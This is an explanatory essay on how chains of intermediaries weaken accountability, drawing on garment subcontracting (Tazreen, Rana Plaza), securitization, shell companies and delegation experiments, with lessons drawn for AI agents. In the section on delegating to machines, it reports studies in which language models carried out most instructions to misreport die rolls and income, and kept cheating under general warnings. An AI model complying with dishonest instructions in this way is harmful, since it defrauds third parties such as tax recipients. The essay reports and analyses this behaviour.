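# How long chains of intermediaries dissolve accountability: garment subcontracting, mortgage securitization, shell companies, and the lessons for AI agents

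## What an intermediary chain is and what makes someone in it answerable

An intermediary chain is a series of parties between the one who starts an activity and the one who carries it out, each acting for or buying from another in the series. A principal is a party for whom another acts, so a firm in the middle of a chain has a principal above it and is the principal of the firm below. People use long chains to make clothes, finance houses and move money across borders. When the activity harms someone, that person usually deals only with the last party in the chain, which may neither have known of the danger nor be able to pay compensation.

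Garment subcontracting is one such chain. A clothing brand, the lead firm that sets price and terms, orders from a supplier, which may pass some of the sewing to another factory. The people who make the clothes may then work in a factory the brand has never heard of.

Mortgage securitization pools home loans and sells investors claims on the repayments, which moves risk along a chain. The lender who approves a loan may sell it soon afterwards, so the loss from a bad loan falls on investors who never saw the borrower's papers.

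Money launderers deliberately build chains of shell companies, which are legally registered companies with no real business of their own. When one shell owns another, which owns a third, an investigator who looks up the owner of a bank account finds only a company's name. The beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the account, stays hidden.

AI agents now form chains too. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal with limited human direction. It delegates when it hands another agent part of its task, along with authority to act and responsibility for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses this transfer of authority and responsibility to distinguish delegation from merely dividing a task into pieces.

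### Answering, blame, compensation and records

Accountability exists when someone can make a known party explain a harm and bear consequences for it. Many writers on the subject start from a definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which comes from the study of European government. Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them every time, but they have to be possible. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information. He also excludes mere transparency, because a body can publish everything about itself without any particular forum examining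 it.

Bovens also points out that the forum is often not the actor's principal. For example, a court does not hire the defendants it tries. This matters in a chain, where each party may hold the next one strictly to account for price and delivery dates while nobody owes an explanation to the worker, borrower or crime victim at the far end.

Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns whether a person deserves blame. On the standard view, which the political theorist Thompson sets out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as his acts or omissions helped to cause it and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Someone can meet that test without having to answer to anybody, and the reverse can also happen. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that a society may hold people accountable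 for a harm they did not directly cause because they are wealthy, can explain what happened or hold senior positions in the organisation.

Legal liability concerns who must compensate the victim, while accountability, as Cooper and colleagues distinguish it, concerns who must answer for what happened. The two often coincide, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault, so a firm can owe money for an accident for which nobody blames it. An insurer can also settle a claim in full without the victim learning why she was hurt.

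That leaves traceability, the ability to reconstruct who did what. The subtitle of *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls it a principle for "operationalizing" accountability in computing, which implies that it is one part of accountability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the other parts as identifiable actors, some mechanism for questioning them, and the possibility of consequences. Some technical standards for tracing are quite demanding. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a design principle of NIST, the US standards agency, that a security-relevant action must be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it was taken. But the same paper observes that the record doesn't establish whether the action was justified. A complete trace can also lead to a company that no longer exists.

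### Four conditions, and how a chain can break them one at a time

A person harmed by a chain of intermediaries needs four things to hold someone in it answerable. It must be possible to identify a particular person or firm whose act or omission helped cause the harm. Someone who could have prevented the harm must have known of the danger. The people who made the decisions must have a stake in the outcome, so that they lose something if it goes badly. And a party legally liable for the harm must have the assets or insurance to pay compensation.

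Identity and knowledge correspond roughly to Thompson's two criteria for blame. A stake gives people a reason to take care before any harm occurs, while a solvent payer matters afterward. Not every remedy needs all four (strict liability doesn't require knowledge), but a chain that breaks any one of them rules out some way of holding someone answerable, even if the others hold.

Suppose a removal firm passes a crate through four crews and the vase inside arrives broken. Every crew saw the "fragile" label, every crew loses part of its fee when something breaks, and the firm's insurer pays the owner in full, but nobody can tell which crew dropped the vase.

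Knowledge can be lost just as easily. A tenant tells her letting agent that the wall behind the boiler is wet. The agent calls a maintenance company, which sends an electrician with a job sheet that mentions only a lack of hot water. The electrician signs the sheet, pays for any repair he has to redo and carries insurance, but nobody tells him about the wet wall. A fire follows that he would have prevented had he known.

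Suppose a recruiter earns a flat fee on the day a haulage company hires a driver. She has read his record of crashes and recommends him anyway. When he crashes again, it is easy to establish that she recommended him knowing his record, but the haulage company compensates the victims. She keeps her fee regardless, so she had no financial stake in how he drove.

The last condition fails when a contractor passes a demolition job to a one-man firm whose only asset is a second-hand digger. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The man knows that a wall is unsound and that he will lose his livelihood if it falls on the house next door. If it does fall and the law gives the neighbour no claim against anyone higher up the chain, she will go without compensation even though she has identified the man responsible.

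### The problem of many hands

Much of the thinking about these failures goes back to *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980). Thompson observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them, which he called the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the whole organisation collectively. His later essay objects to collective blame because, if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

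Thompson's alternative is to examine individuals one by one and to be strict about their excuses. Consider the claim "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation it is often true, because people in it are replaceable. But if it excuses one person it excuses each of the possible replacements in turn, and then nobody is responsible. So he counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. He treats "I had no choice" as a claim about a narrow range of options, like that of a sea captain who must lose either his cargo or his ship, and asks which options were realistically open. (Whether onlookers do blame people less for acting through others is a separate question, on which there are experiments.)

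Judging excuses strictly lets us assign much of the blame to individuals, though Thompson concedes that it doesn't let us assign all of it. In a disaster the size of a major oil spill, the combined faults of the people involved still look small compared with the harm.

Philosophers dispute whether responsibility can disappear when enough people share an act or only becomes hard to locate. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply to Thompson that conclusions about shortfalls of responsibility "in principle" are too hasty, and they attribute the error mainly to method. The dispute matters in practice because better records and clearer duties might help if responsibility is only hard to locate, but they would not bring it back if it had disappeared.

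The computing literature leans toward the second view. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996. She also identified three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and an industry that owns its products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her argument that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from where someone made the decision. The problem arises at four levels: no one person in a company makes all the development decisions; separate teams write separate modules, some of which come from outside; finished systems depend on other systems; and hardware can fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers now build on models that other companies trained. Cooper and colleagues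 nonetheless regard tracing a harm through these layers as an "addressable technical challenge".

Holding someone accountable is harder in a chain of separate firms than inside one company. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that writers on accountability have concentrated on single organisations, whereas software services now come from several organisations, each controlling its own part. An actor may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. Inside one company, a manager can order a subordinate to open the files, and a victim can sue the company as a whole. In a chain, each firm has its own files and bank account, and a firm at one end may have no contract with the firm at the other.

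### Facts that get lost, facts nobody wants, and facts someone hides

Cooper and colleagues say that when nobody accepts blame, the reason may be "genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance". In a chain, it helps to divide the avoidance further, into chosen ignorance and deliberate concealment. Suppose a buyer never learns that a workshop keeps its fire exit locked. If the inspector noted it but an agent left it out when summarising forty reports, the information was lost honestly. If the buyer had asked the agent to stop forwarding inspection reports, the buyer chose ignorance. If the workshop's owner unlocked the door for the inspector's visit and locked it again afterwards, the owner deliberately concealed the problem.

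The buyer's file looks the same in all three cases, but the blame differs. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and courts can treat willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of facts that one strongly suspects, as knowledge. A better form or a shared database should reduce honest loss, but it will do little for a buyer who does not want to read it, and a workshop owner who is hiding something will enter false data.

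A chain can lose most warnings even when everyone in it is honest. Suppose each hand-over passes on a warning with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The warning then survives *n* hand-overs with probability 0.8 to the power *n*, which is 80% after one, 64% after two, 51% after three, 41% after four and 33% after five. For 90% of warnings to survive five hand-overs, each hand-over would have to work about 98% of the time.

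A lack of warnings at the top is therefore weak evidence of safety. If 100 of a brand's 1,000 factories have a serious hazard, each hazard sets off one warning, and there are no false alarms, about 33 warnings reach the brand. It hears nothing from the other 967 factories, of which 67 are dangerous, so a silent factory has a 7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before any warnings arrived. An executive who understands this can hardly plead that nobody told him. Under Thompson's standard, which fits this case well, he is answerable if he should have known that failures of this kind were probable, even if he could not have foreseen the particular one.

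The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and real hand-overs are not independent. A warning that would cost money or delay an order is more likely to be lost at every step than a harmless one, so fewer than one in three of the most important warnings may get through. The arithmetic shows why outsiders find it hard to tell honest loss from chosen ignorance. A principal who goes from two hand-overs to five cuts the share of warnings that reach him from 64% to 33% without asking anyone to suppress anything. A direct line from the workshop floor to the principal, with one hand-over at the same 0.8, would raise that share to 80% without changing the chain of production.

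### Why chains exist

Most chains form for ordinary reasons, such as specialization. A firm that only makes zips makes them better and more cheaply than a fashion house would. Cobbe and colleagues describe the same pressure in AI, where most organisations buy advanced capabilities as a service because building them in-house takes scarce expertise and large amounts of data and computing power. Economists use transaction costs, the expense of negotiating, monitoring and coping with uncertainty, to explain why firms do some jobs themselves and contract out others. Tomašev and colleagues expect an AI agent to face much the same choice between doing a task itself and passing it to another agent.

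Chains can also make capital cheaper. A lender that sells its loans gets its money back at once and can lend again, and investors who could not assess an individual mortgage can hold a small share of thousands. Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in, lets strangers invest together without checking one another's wealth. It also lets a firm put a risky venture into a separate company so that its failure does not bankrupt the rest of the firm, but it can leave a victim with a claim against a company that has no assets. Companies with no business of their own also have lawful uses, such as holding a property or preparing a merger.

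The length of a chain is not evidence of wrongdoing. Thompson's own remedy for the problem of many hands adds more people, because it appoints overseers whose specific duty is to find and correct faults in how an organisation works. An injured worker may well be better off at the bottom of a five-firm chain, if each firm keeps records and the lead firm is liable and insured, than with a single employer who rents the building, leases the machines and owns nothing.

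## How acting through others changes conduct and blame

A chain of intermediaries can lose a name, a warning, a stake in the outcome or a solvent payer. Economists have also tested what effect an intermediary has when none of these is lost, by having strangers play simple games for real money. Most are versions of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum between himself and a recipient who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, so the amount dictators give away is a rough measure of how much they care about being fair or looking fair.

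### Sharing money through someone else

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient. Some decided themselves and others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

The principals did not have to order anyone to be selfish. They chose whom to hire, and they tended to pick the agents who gave away the least, according to a summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022). *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the dictator feels less responsible because somebody else decides, and the agent feels that he is only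 carrying out orders. An agent who wants to be hired again also has a reason to be stingy without being told.

Responsibility can weaken in the same way when two people decide together. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave players a choice between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. Most players who decided alone chose the equal split. In another version, two players chose at the same time, and the stranger got $1 only if both picked the selfish option. Each player was then much more likely to pick it, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

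Each of those players has the poor excuse that the other could have prevented the harm. When both pick the selfish option, either could have secured the stranger her $5 by choosing differently, so each choice was necessary for the outcome. Thompson's method of examining people one at a time would hold both responsible.

### Who gets punished

Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to know whom the victims blame. They put students from two Zurich universities into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, each worth 3 Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points to himself, 9 to player B and 1 to each of two receivers. In some treatments A could pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. The receivers knew who had decided what, and one of them could then spend a point to take up to seven points away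 from the others. The researchers used this punishment to measure whom the receivers held responsible.

| What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split himself | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A passed the choice to B, who chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A let a die decide, and the unfair split came up | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or pass the choice on, and B chose the unfair split | 1.53 | 2.85 |

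In the first two rows, the receivers took about the same total from A and B together, 5.02 and 5.27 points. Delegation moved most of the punishment from A to B, although both gained equally from the unfair split and A could have prevented it by choosing the fair one. Delegating to a die protected A less, since the receivers had nobody else to punish, but A still lost less than the 4.64 points that the receivers in that treatment took when he chose the unfair split directly.

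The players acted as if they understood this. The share of As who delegated was 17% when the receivers could not punish and 56% when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, because enough Bs chose the unfair split. An A who delegated could expect 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split directly and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one directly. In a version that ran for ten rounds with changing partners, the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, while the receivers' pattern of punishment stayed the same.

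Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula to explain how the receivers assigned blame. A player is responsible for an unfair outcome to the extent that his move raised its probability. In the experiment, the chance of the unfair split was about 39% before anyone had moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, because 8 of the 20 Bs who were given the choice chose the unfair split. When B chose it, the chance rose from 40% to 100%, so A accounts for about 2% of the total rise and B for the rest. In the treatment where A had no unfair option of his own, delegating raised the chance from 50% to 64%, so A's share was 29%.

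The receivers punished A more than the formula predicted. He bore about 25% of the combined punishment in the first case and 35% in the second. Still, the formula predicted punishment across the treatments better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on bad intentions. It also implies, though the experiment did not test this directly, that a principal in a chain adds little to the risk by picking a delegate at random but a great deal by picking one because he is likely to cut corners, as Hamman and colleagues' principals did. Onlookers might not notice the difference, since they would need to know what the principal knew about the candidates.

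In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, B was free to be fair, but many intermediaries are not, because a buyer can set a price so low that the supplier has nothing left to share. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested a similar situation. A dictator could either split $10 with a poorer player directly or take some or all of the money from an intermediary, who had to share whatever remained. A fourth player watched and could punish only the dictator. Dictators who took the whole $10 from the intermediary were punished less than those who kept it all in the direct game, even though the poorer player got nothing in either case and the intermediary had no decision to make. Each subject played all four roles, so those who punished had already been the dictator or knew they would be. In a separate study, Coffman found that people also reward charity less when it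 goes through an intermediary.

In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors*, Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2017) let a powerful buyer trade with one of two sellers. Sellers punished low prices significantly less when an auction had produced them than when the buyer had dictated the same terms, even though the buyer chose to hold the auction and the people who must live on the price were no better off. In all these games, people blame whoever made the last visible decision, even when someone earlier had left that person little to decide.

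### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang also gave some players a free way to avoid finding out what their choice would do to the other person. Many players took it, and they behaved less generously than players who knew the consequences from the start. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result after controlling for other explanations and repeating the experiment double-blind, so that not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what.

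Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* calls the original paper arguably the most influential in experimental economics on strategic ignorance. Its finding is a problem for anyone hoping to fix chains with better information, because the players who stayed ignorant could have learned the facts with one click. If they had cared only about the money, they would have had no reason to avoid the information, and if they had cared only about the other person, they would have wanted it. Staying ignorant makes sense for someone who wants to take the money and also think well of himself.

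The nearest legal counterpart of this conduct is willful blindness. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The lawyer wrote a letter saying he had found no infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a party is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows of the infringement, but that willful blindness counts as knowledge, and that Pentalpha had been willfully blind.

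Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test for willful blindness, a defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court meant the test to require more than recklessness or negligence, and it rejected a looser standard that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had no convincing reason to treat it as such. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the ruling was the first in which the Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and the standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

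Suppose a buyer orders 50,000 shirts at a price that looks too low for a safe factory and never asks where the supplier will have them sewn. If the danger has not crossed her mind, she does not meet the first part of the test and is at worst negligent. If she is all but certain that the factory is unsafe, she meets the first part, but the second is still hard to prove because not asking is hard to describe as a deliberate action. A prosecutor would look for something she did, such as cancelling a factory visit or removing a question about fire exits from the order form. Without such an act, she would probably avoid conviction.

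A second buyer tells his staff to stop sending him reports on factory conditions. That order is plainly a deliberate action, but he can dispute that he believed anything was wrong. He may argue that the reports were filling his inbox and that he thought the factories were sound. If he gave the order the week after somebody wrote to him about a locked exit, a court can infer from the timing what he suspected.

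So the test applies more easily to the second buyer than to the first, although the workers face the same risk in both cases. It also rarely applies to a buyer whose chain is so long that most warnings never reach him, because he neither forms a strong suspicion nor acts to avoid one.

### Delegating a lie to a machine

People can now delegate to software as well as to other people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used a standard test of honesty, in which participants see a die roll, report the number, and earn one cent for each spot they report. In this version, everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting them honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

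In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. A second group wrote rules telling the program what to report for each possible roll, and about 75% of them told it to be truthful. A third group trained the program by picking one of three sets of example reports (accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes), and about half picked the accurate set. The last group set a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures among those who did were almost the same.

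Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the principal has to spell out. Someone writing a rule must type that a 2 should become a 6, while someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to increase it, without stating the lie.

The size of the last drop is less certain, because the researchers counted every dial position except full accuracy as cheating. Someone who set the dial at random would count as honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is about the rate the researchers found. A random pick among the three training sets would be honest a third of the time. A person who nudged the dial one notch may also have meant something milder than a person who wrote a false rule. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers themselves instead of these categories, and when they reworded the ends of the dial, so the ranking of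 the interfaces is better established than the 15% figure.

They had also expected more people to delegate with the vaguer interfaces, but about half delegated regardless of the interface. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people seek out deniability. Participants in Zurich did seek it out, but receivers there could punish them. Nobody could punish participants in the die-roll task, and those who delegated seem mostly to have used whatever cover was available.

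The researchers then let 390 people write instructions in ordinary English, one set for a human agent and one for a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. A further 975 people acted as the human agents and earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted. They still carried out only about 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, compared with about 95% for the machine agents.

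A second set of experiments replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here principals did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting the machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and the human 85.0%. When told to declare nothing, human agents complied about 26% of the time and machines about 61%. Both refused outright and declared the full income 35% of the time, but humans compromised by declaring part of it 39% of the time, compared with 4% for machines.

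Adding a warning to the instructions reduced cheating, but a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness did much less than a flat statement that the agent was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. The flat statement worked best at the end of the user's own instructions, which is the least practical place for it because someone who wants a machine to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to dissuade. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating under every warning except the flat one. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

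In one supplementary study, which closely resembles Hamman and colleagues' experiment, principals could look at agents' past die-roll reports and choose one to act for them. They preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

Other studies of delegating to machines have found more favourable results. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they put enough into a common fund. In that game the principal suffers if his agent is selfish and the fund falls short, whereas someone who cheats on a die roll takes a few cents from a researcher. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) tested how people treat a language model that decides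 in another player's place. People were about as generous when the player had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random (0.53 against 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour). Payoffs also did not fall when players could delegate in secret, although players handed over 41% of their decisions. Neither result contradicts Köbis and colleagues, who studied whether people will ask for a lie, but both count against a general claim that delegating to machines makes people behave worse.

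### From the laboratory to the firm

All this evidence comes from individuals playing for small sums. Full cheating in the die-roll task gained a participant 25 cents, and the unfair split in Zurich gave A 12 francs more than the fair one. People might be more or less careful with a million dollars at stake. The samples behind the most important results are also modest. Delegation tripled under threat of punishment, from 6 people out of 35 to 20 out of 36, which is very unlikely to be chance, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. In online studies, it is also hard to know who is answering. For the tax experiment, Köbis and colleagues recruited 993 people to act as principals, then excluded 41 as probable bots and 257 for instructions that made no sense.

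The die-roll task is more realistic than its small stakes suggest. People who cheat in it are more likely to dodge fares on public transport, and other researchers have linked cheating in the task to misconduct at school and to deceptive selling. But these findings are about individuals, and they don't show that a company with a compliance department will act like the average of its employees.

The most important limit of the Zurich experiment is that it does not show how much real outsourcing is motivated by avoiding punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed every ordinary reason to delegate, such as a delegate's skill or lower costs, so their results are convincing evidence that this motive alone can cause delegation. But in most supply chains, specialization and price may account for nearly all outsourcing. Their one piece of evidence from business is that a consultancy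 called the McShane Group advertised temporary executives who would take the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent boss could start "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor". This suggests that some firms expect customers to pay for help avoiding blame.

In some ways the games may understate how well real chains protect the party at the top, and in others they may overstate it. The receivers in Zurich punished A only lightly even though they could see everything, and a garment worker who has never heard of the brand cannot blame it at all. But A and B were anonymous students with equal payoffs, while a famous brand is easier for journalists to write about than an unknown workshop and has more money for a court to award. The experiments also involved no courts, and the law can assign liability by rule, regardless of whom bystanders would punish.

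The experiments also did not test longer chains. Coffman's dictators and Bartling and Fischbacher's player A each had only one intermediary, and player B could not pass the decision on again. A fifth intermediary might shift as much blame as the first or hardly any, and it might also make onlookers suspect the principal of hiding something.

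## Garment subcontracting and the factories brands said they did not use

In the Zurich experiment, a single intermediary shifted most of the punishment away from the person who could have prevented the unfair outcome. A clothing order often passes through two intermediaries, a middleman and a factory, and sometimes through a third that the brand never approved.

### How an order reaches an unapproved workshop

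For *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (2021), Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca obtained the records of an Asian middleman, a firm that matches clothing brands with factories in developing countries and supervises production. A brand sends its order to the middleman, which places it with a factory on its authorized list. Every factory on the list has passed a building inspection, but inspectors visit only about once a year.

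The factory may sew the clothes itself or pass the order to another workshop. Buyers generally allow subcontracting as long as the factory tells them, through the middleman. In practice, factories tell them only when the other workshop is also on the authorized list. Otherwise, the brand has no reason to think the work has left the approved factory.

The middleman learns when a factory has passed an order on to another workshop, because it sends an employee to check every order for defects and the factory tells him where to find the clothes. He checks only the clothes, since inspecting buildings is somebody else's job. The workshop's address therefore reaches the middleman, one step from the brand. Before the Rana Plaza disaster of 2013, the part of the middleman's business that Caro and colleagues studied did not record that address.

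In one order in the records, the middleman ordered 144 pieces of sleepwear from a factory in Vietnam on 10 September 2013, for delivery on 12 December. The clothes arrived on that date, but an unauthorized workshop had made them, and the buyer could not have known this from the delivery.

Caro and colleagues disguised the prices in their data, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a factory usually receives $4.00 for a shirt that costs $3.60 to make. A buyer offers $3.00. The factory fears losing later orders if it refuses, but it would lose 60 cents on every shirt it made itself. A nearby workshop, which pays lower wages and has spent nothing on fire exits, will supply the shirts for $2.70 each.

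| Party | What it learns about where the sewing happens | What it gets in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | The name of the approved factory | Shirts for $3.00 each, plus the middleman's fee |
| Middleman | The approved factory's name and, at the quality check, the workshop's address | Its fee |
| Approved factory | Everything | A profit of 30 cents a shirt in place of a loss of 60 cents |
| Workshop | Which factory hired it, and perhaps the brand on the label | $2.70 a shirt, out of which it pays for cloth, wages and the building |

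Everyone above the workshop gains from the arrangement, and the people who sew the shirts bear the risk.

### The fire at Tazreen Fashions

On 24 November 2012 a fire at Tazreen Fashions, a factory on the outskirts of Dhaka, killed 112 of the 984 people at work there, including 69 on the third floor, and injured more than 200. According to the police charge sheet, the building had no emergency exit, and guards told the workers that the alarm was a drill, sent them back to their floors and locked the gate.

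Clothes for a large American retailer were found in the Tazreen factory. Caro and colleagues recount that the retailer's order had gone to an authorized factory and reached Tazreen through unauthorized subcontracting. The approval covered only the first factory's building, so it did not protect the workers who made the clothes.

Within 13 months of the fire, the police had charged 13 people, including the factory's owner, Delwar Hossain, and his wife, with culpable homicide and death by negligence. But by November 2026, fourteen years after the fire, the court had heard only 19 of 104 witnesses. The prosecution cannot get the others to attend, even with arrest warrants, and no witness appeared in 2018 or 2020. At the average pace since testimony began in 2016, hearing the remaining 85 would take almost 50 years. The next hearing is due on 7 January 2027.

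Hossain is on bail. His lawyer calls the fire an accident and points out that he was not there, although she accepts that an owner cannot escape responsibility. A fourth-floor supervisor who broke a leg and hurt his spine that day now works as a guard and is still asking for compensation. In Bovens's terms, the victims have an actor and a forum but, after fourteen years, no judgement, and consequences are beginning to look unlikely.

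### The collapse of Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, five months after the Tazreen fire, Rana Plaza collapsed during the morning shift. The building, in Savar near Dhaka, housed five garment factories. The collapse killed 1,136 people, according to case documents cited in *Court to hear arguments afresh in Rana Plaza corruption case* (2026), a report by Bangladesh's state news agency, BSS. Other published death counts range from 1,129 to 1,138, and counts of the injured range from 1,167 to over 2,500. After DNA tests, 105 bodies were still unidentified.

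In 2006 the local municipality approved a six-storey shopping complex on the site. Two years later it received an application for four more storeys, and officials then allowed garment factories to move in. These details come from the charge sheet in a corruption case, which the newspaper Prothom Alo summarised in October 2026 when it reported that the court had postponed closing arguments.

The police also accuse 41 people of threatening workers with the loss of their jobs if they refused to work in conditions known to be hazardous, according to *Nine years into Rana Plaza collapse, court has only finished hearing plaintiff's statement* (2022), a report by the news site bdnews24. If the accusation is true, people in the building knew of the danger that morning and the workers had reason to fear it, but that knowledge did not reach anyone able and willing to stop the work.

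Workshops in Rana Plaza made clothes for Benetton, Primark and other well-known brands. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting*, many of the companies said they had not known their orders had gone there. Caro and colleagues report a slightly different claim, that the brands had not placed orders with any factory in the building. A brand whose paperwork names another factory can truthfully make the second claim even if it suspected that the work would go somewhere else.

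The Rana Plaza criminal cases have moved almost as slowly as the Tazreen trial. In the main case, over the deaths, the investigation took two years, partly because the government would not give permission to charge six officials. The police eventually charged them without it. Seven defendants then challenged the charges, and a higher court halted the case for about five years. Testimony began in January 2022, and by April 2026 the court had heard 145 of 594 witnesses, according to Prothom Alo's *শ্রমিক হত্যার বিচার ১৩ বছরেও হয়নি* (2026) (roughly, "Thirteen years on, still no verdict on the killing of the workers"). Of the 37 remaining defendants, only the building's owner, Sohel Rana, is in prison. Ajker Patrika's *রানা প্লাজা ধস* (2026) reported that no witness had testified by April 2026 in a second case, over building code breaches.

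The corruption case has come closest to a verdict. The Anti-Corruption Commission at first left Rana out because the building was in his father's name. It added him after finding that he was mainly responsible for overseeing it. The other seven surviving defendants are a former mayor and municipal staff, including engineers and a town planner. The court had heard 19 of 20 prosecution witnesses and was due to give judgment on 1 September 2026, but it reopened the arguments. On 6 October, while the judge was on leave, it postponed them to 28 October. Rana received a three-year sentence in 2017, but that was for failing to submit a statement of his wealth.

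Compensation came from outside these cases. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, led a donors' fund that helped 2,889 injured workers and families of the dead, Prothom Alo reported. Many of the injured still have no work. Caro and colleagues cite Guardian reports that Primark would pay victims a further £6 million, in March 2014, and that Benetton was donating $1.1 million to the victims' fund, in April 2015. Benetton's donation, made two years after the collapse, works out at about $380 for each person the fund helped. The fund gave victims a solvent source of payment, which the subcontracting chain had not. But a donation leaves open whether the donor owed anything, and the money was not tied to what any particular brand had known.

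### What 32,477 orders showed

After the collapse, one of the middleman's lines of business began to record where its orders actually went. Suppliers did not know about the recording and faced no penalty, so they apparently kept telling the quality checkers the truth. Caro and colleagues analysed all 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014, and found that the factories had sent 36.4% of them to unauthorized workshops.

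Factories differed sharply. Over the eight months, 128 of them never used an unauthorized workshop, 26 sent out every order, and the other 72 sent out about half. Caro and colleagues infer that factories behave as if they had chosen a level of subcontracting strategically. Rates also varied by country. Roughly half the orders placed in China, Cambodia and Vietnam went to unauthorized workshops, compared with 0.15% (about six of some 4,100) in Bangladesh, where the two disasters happened. The attention that Bangladesh was receiving after Rana Plaza may explain the low figure.

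To find out what made subcontracting more likely, Caro and colleagues used a regression that compares orders within the same factory. The largest effect came from the previous order. If the factory had subcontracted it, the next was about 31 percentage points more likely to be subcontracted too, an increase equal to 87% of the average rate. A backlog could explain this, because a factory with too much work will send out several orders in a row. Convenience could also explain it, since it makes little sense to sew one order and send out the other when both are for the same shirt in different colours.

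Price had a smaller effect. When a buyer paid 25% less than the factory usually received for that kind of garment, as happened with about one order in eight, the chance of subcontracting rose by 3.3 percentage points, or 9%. A 10% cut raised the chance by 4% in relative terms. Cause could also run the other way, because a buyer who suspects that a supplier will use a cheap workshop may offer less from the start. Caro and colleagues used the factory's earlier prices to separate the two possibilities, but they acknowledge that the data are observational.

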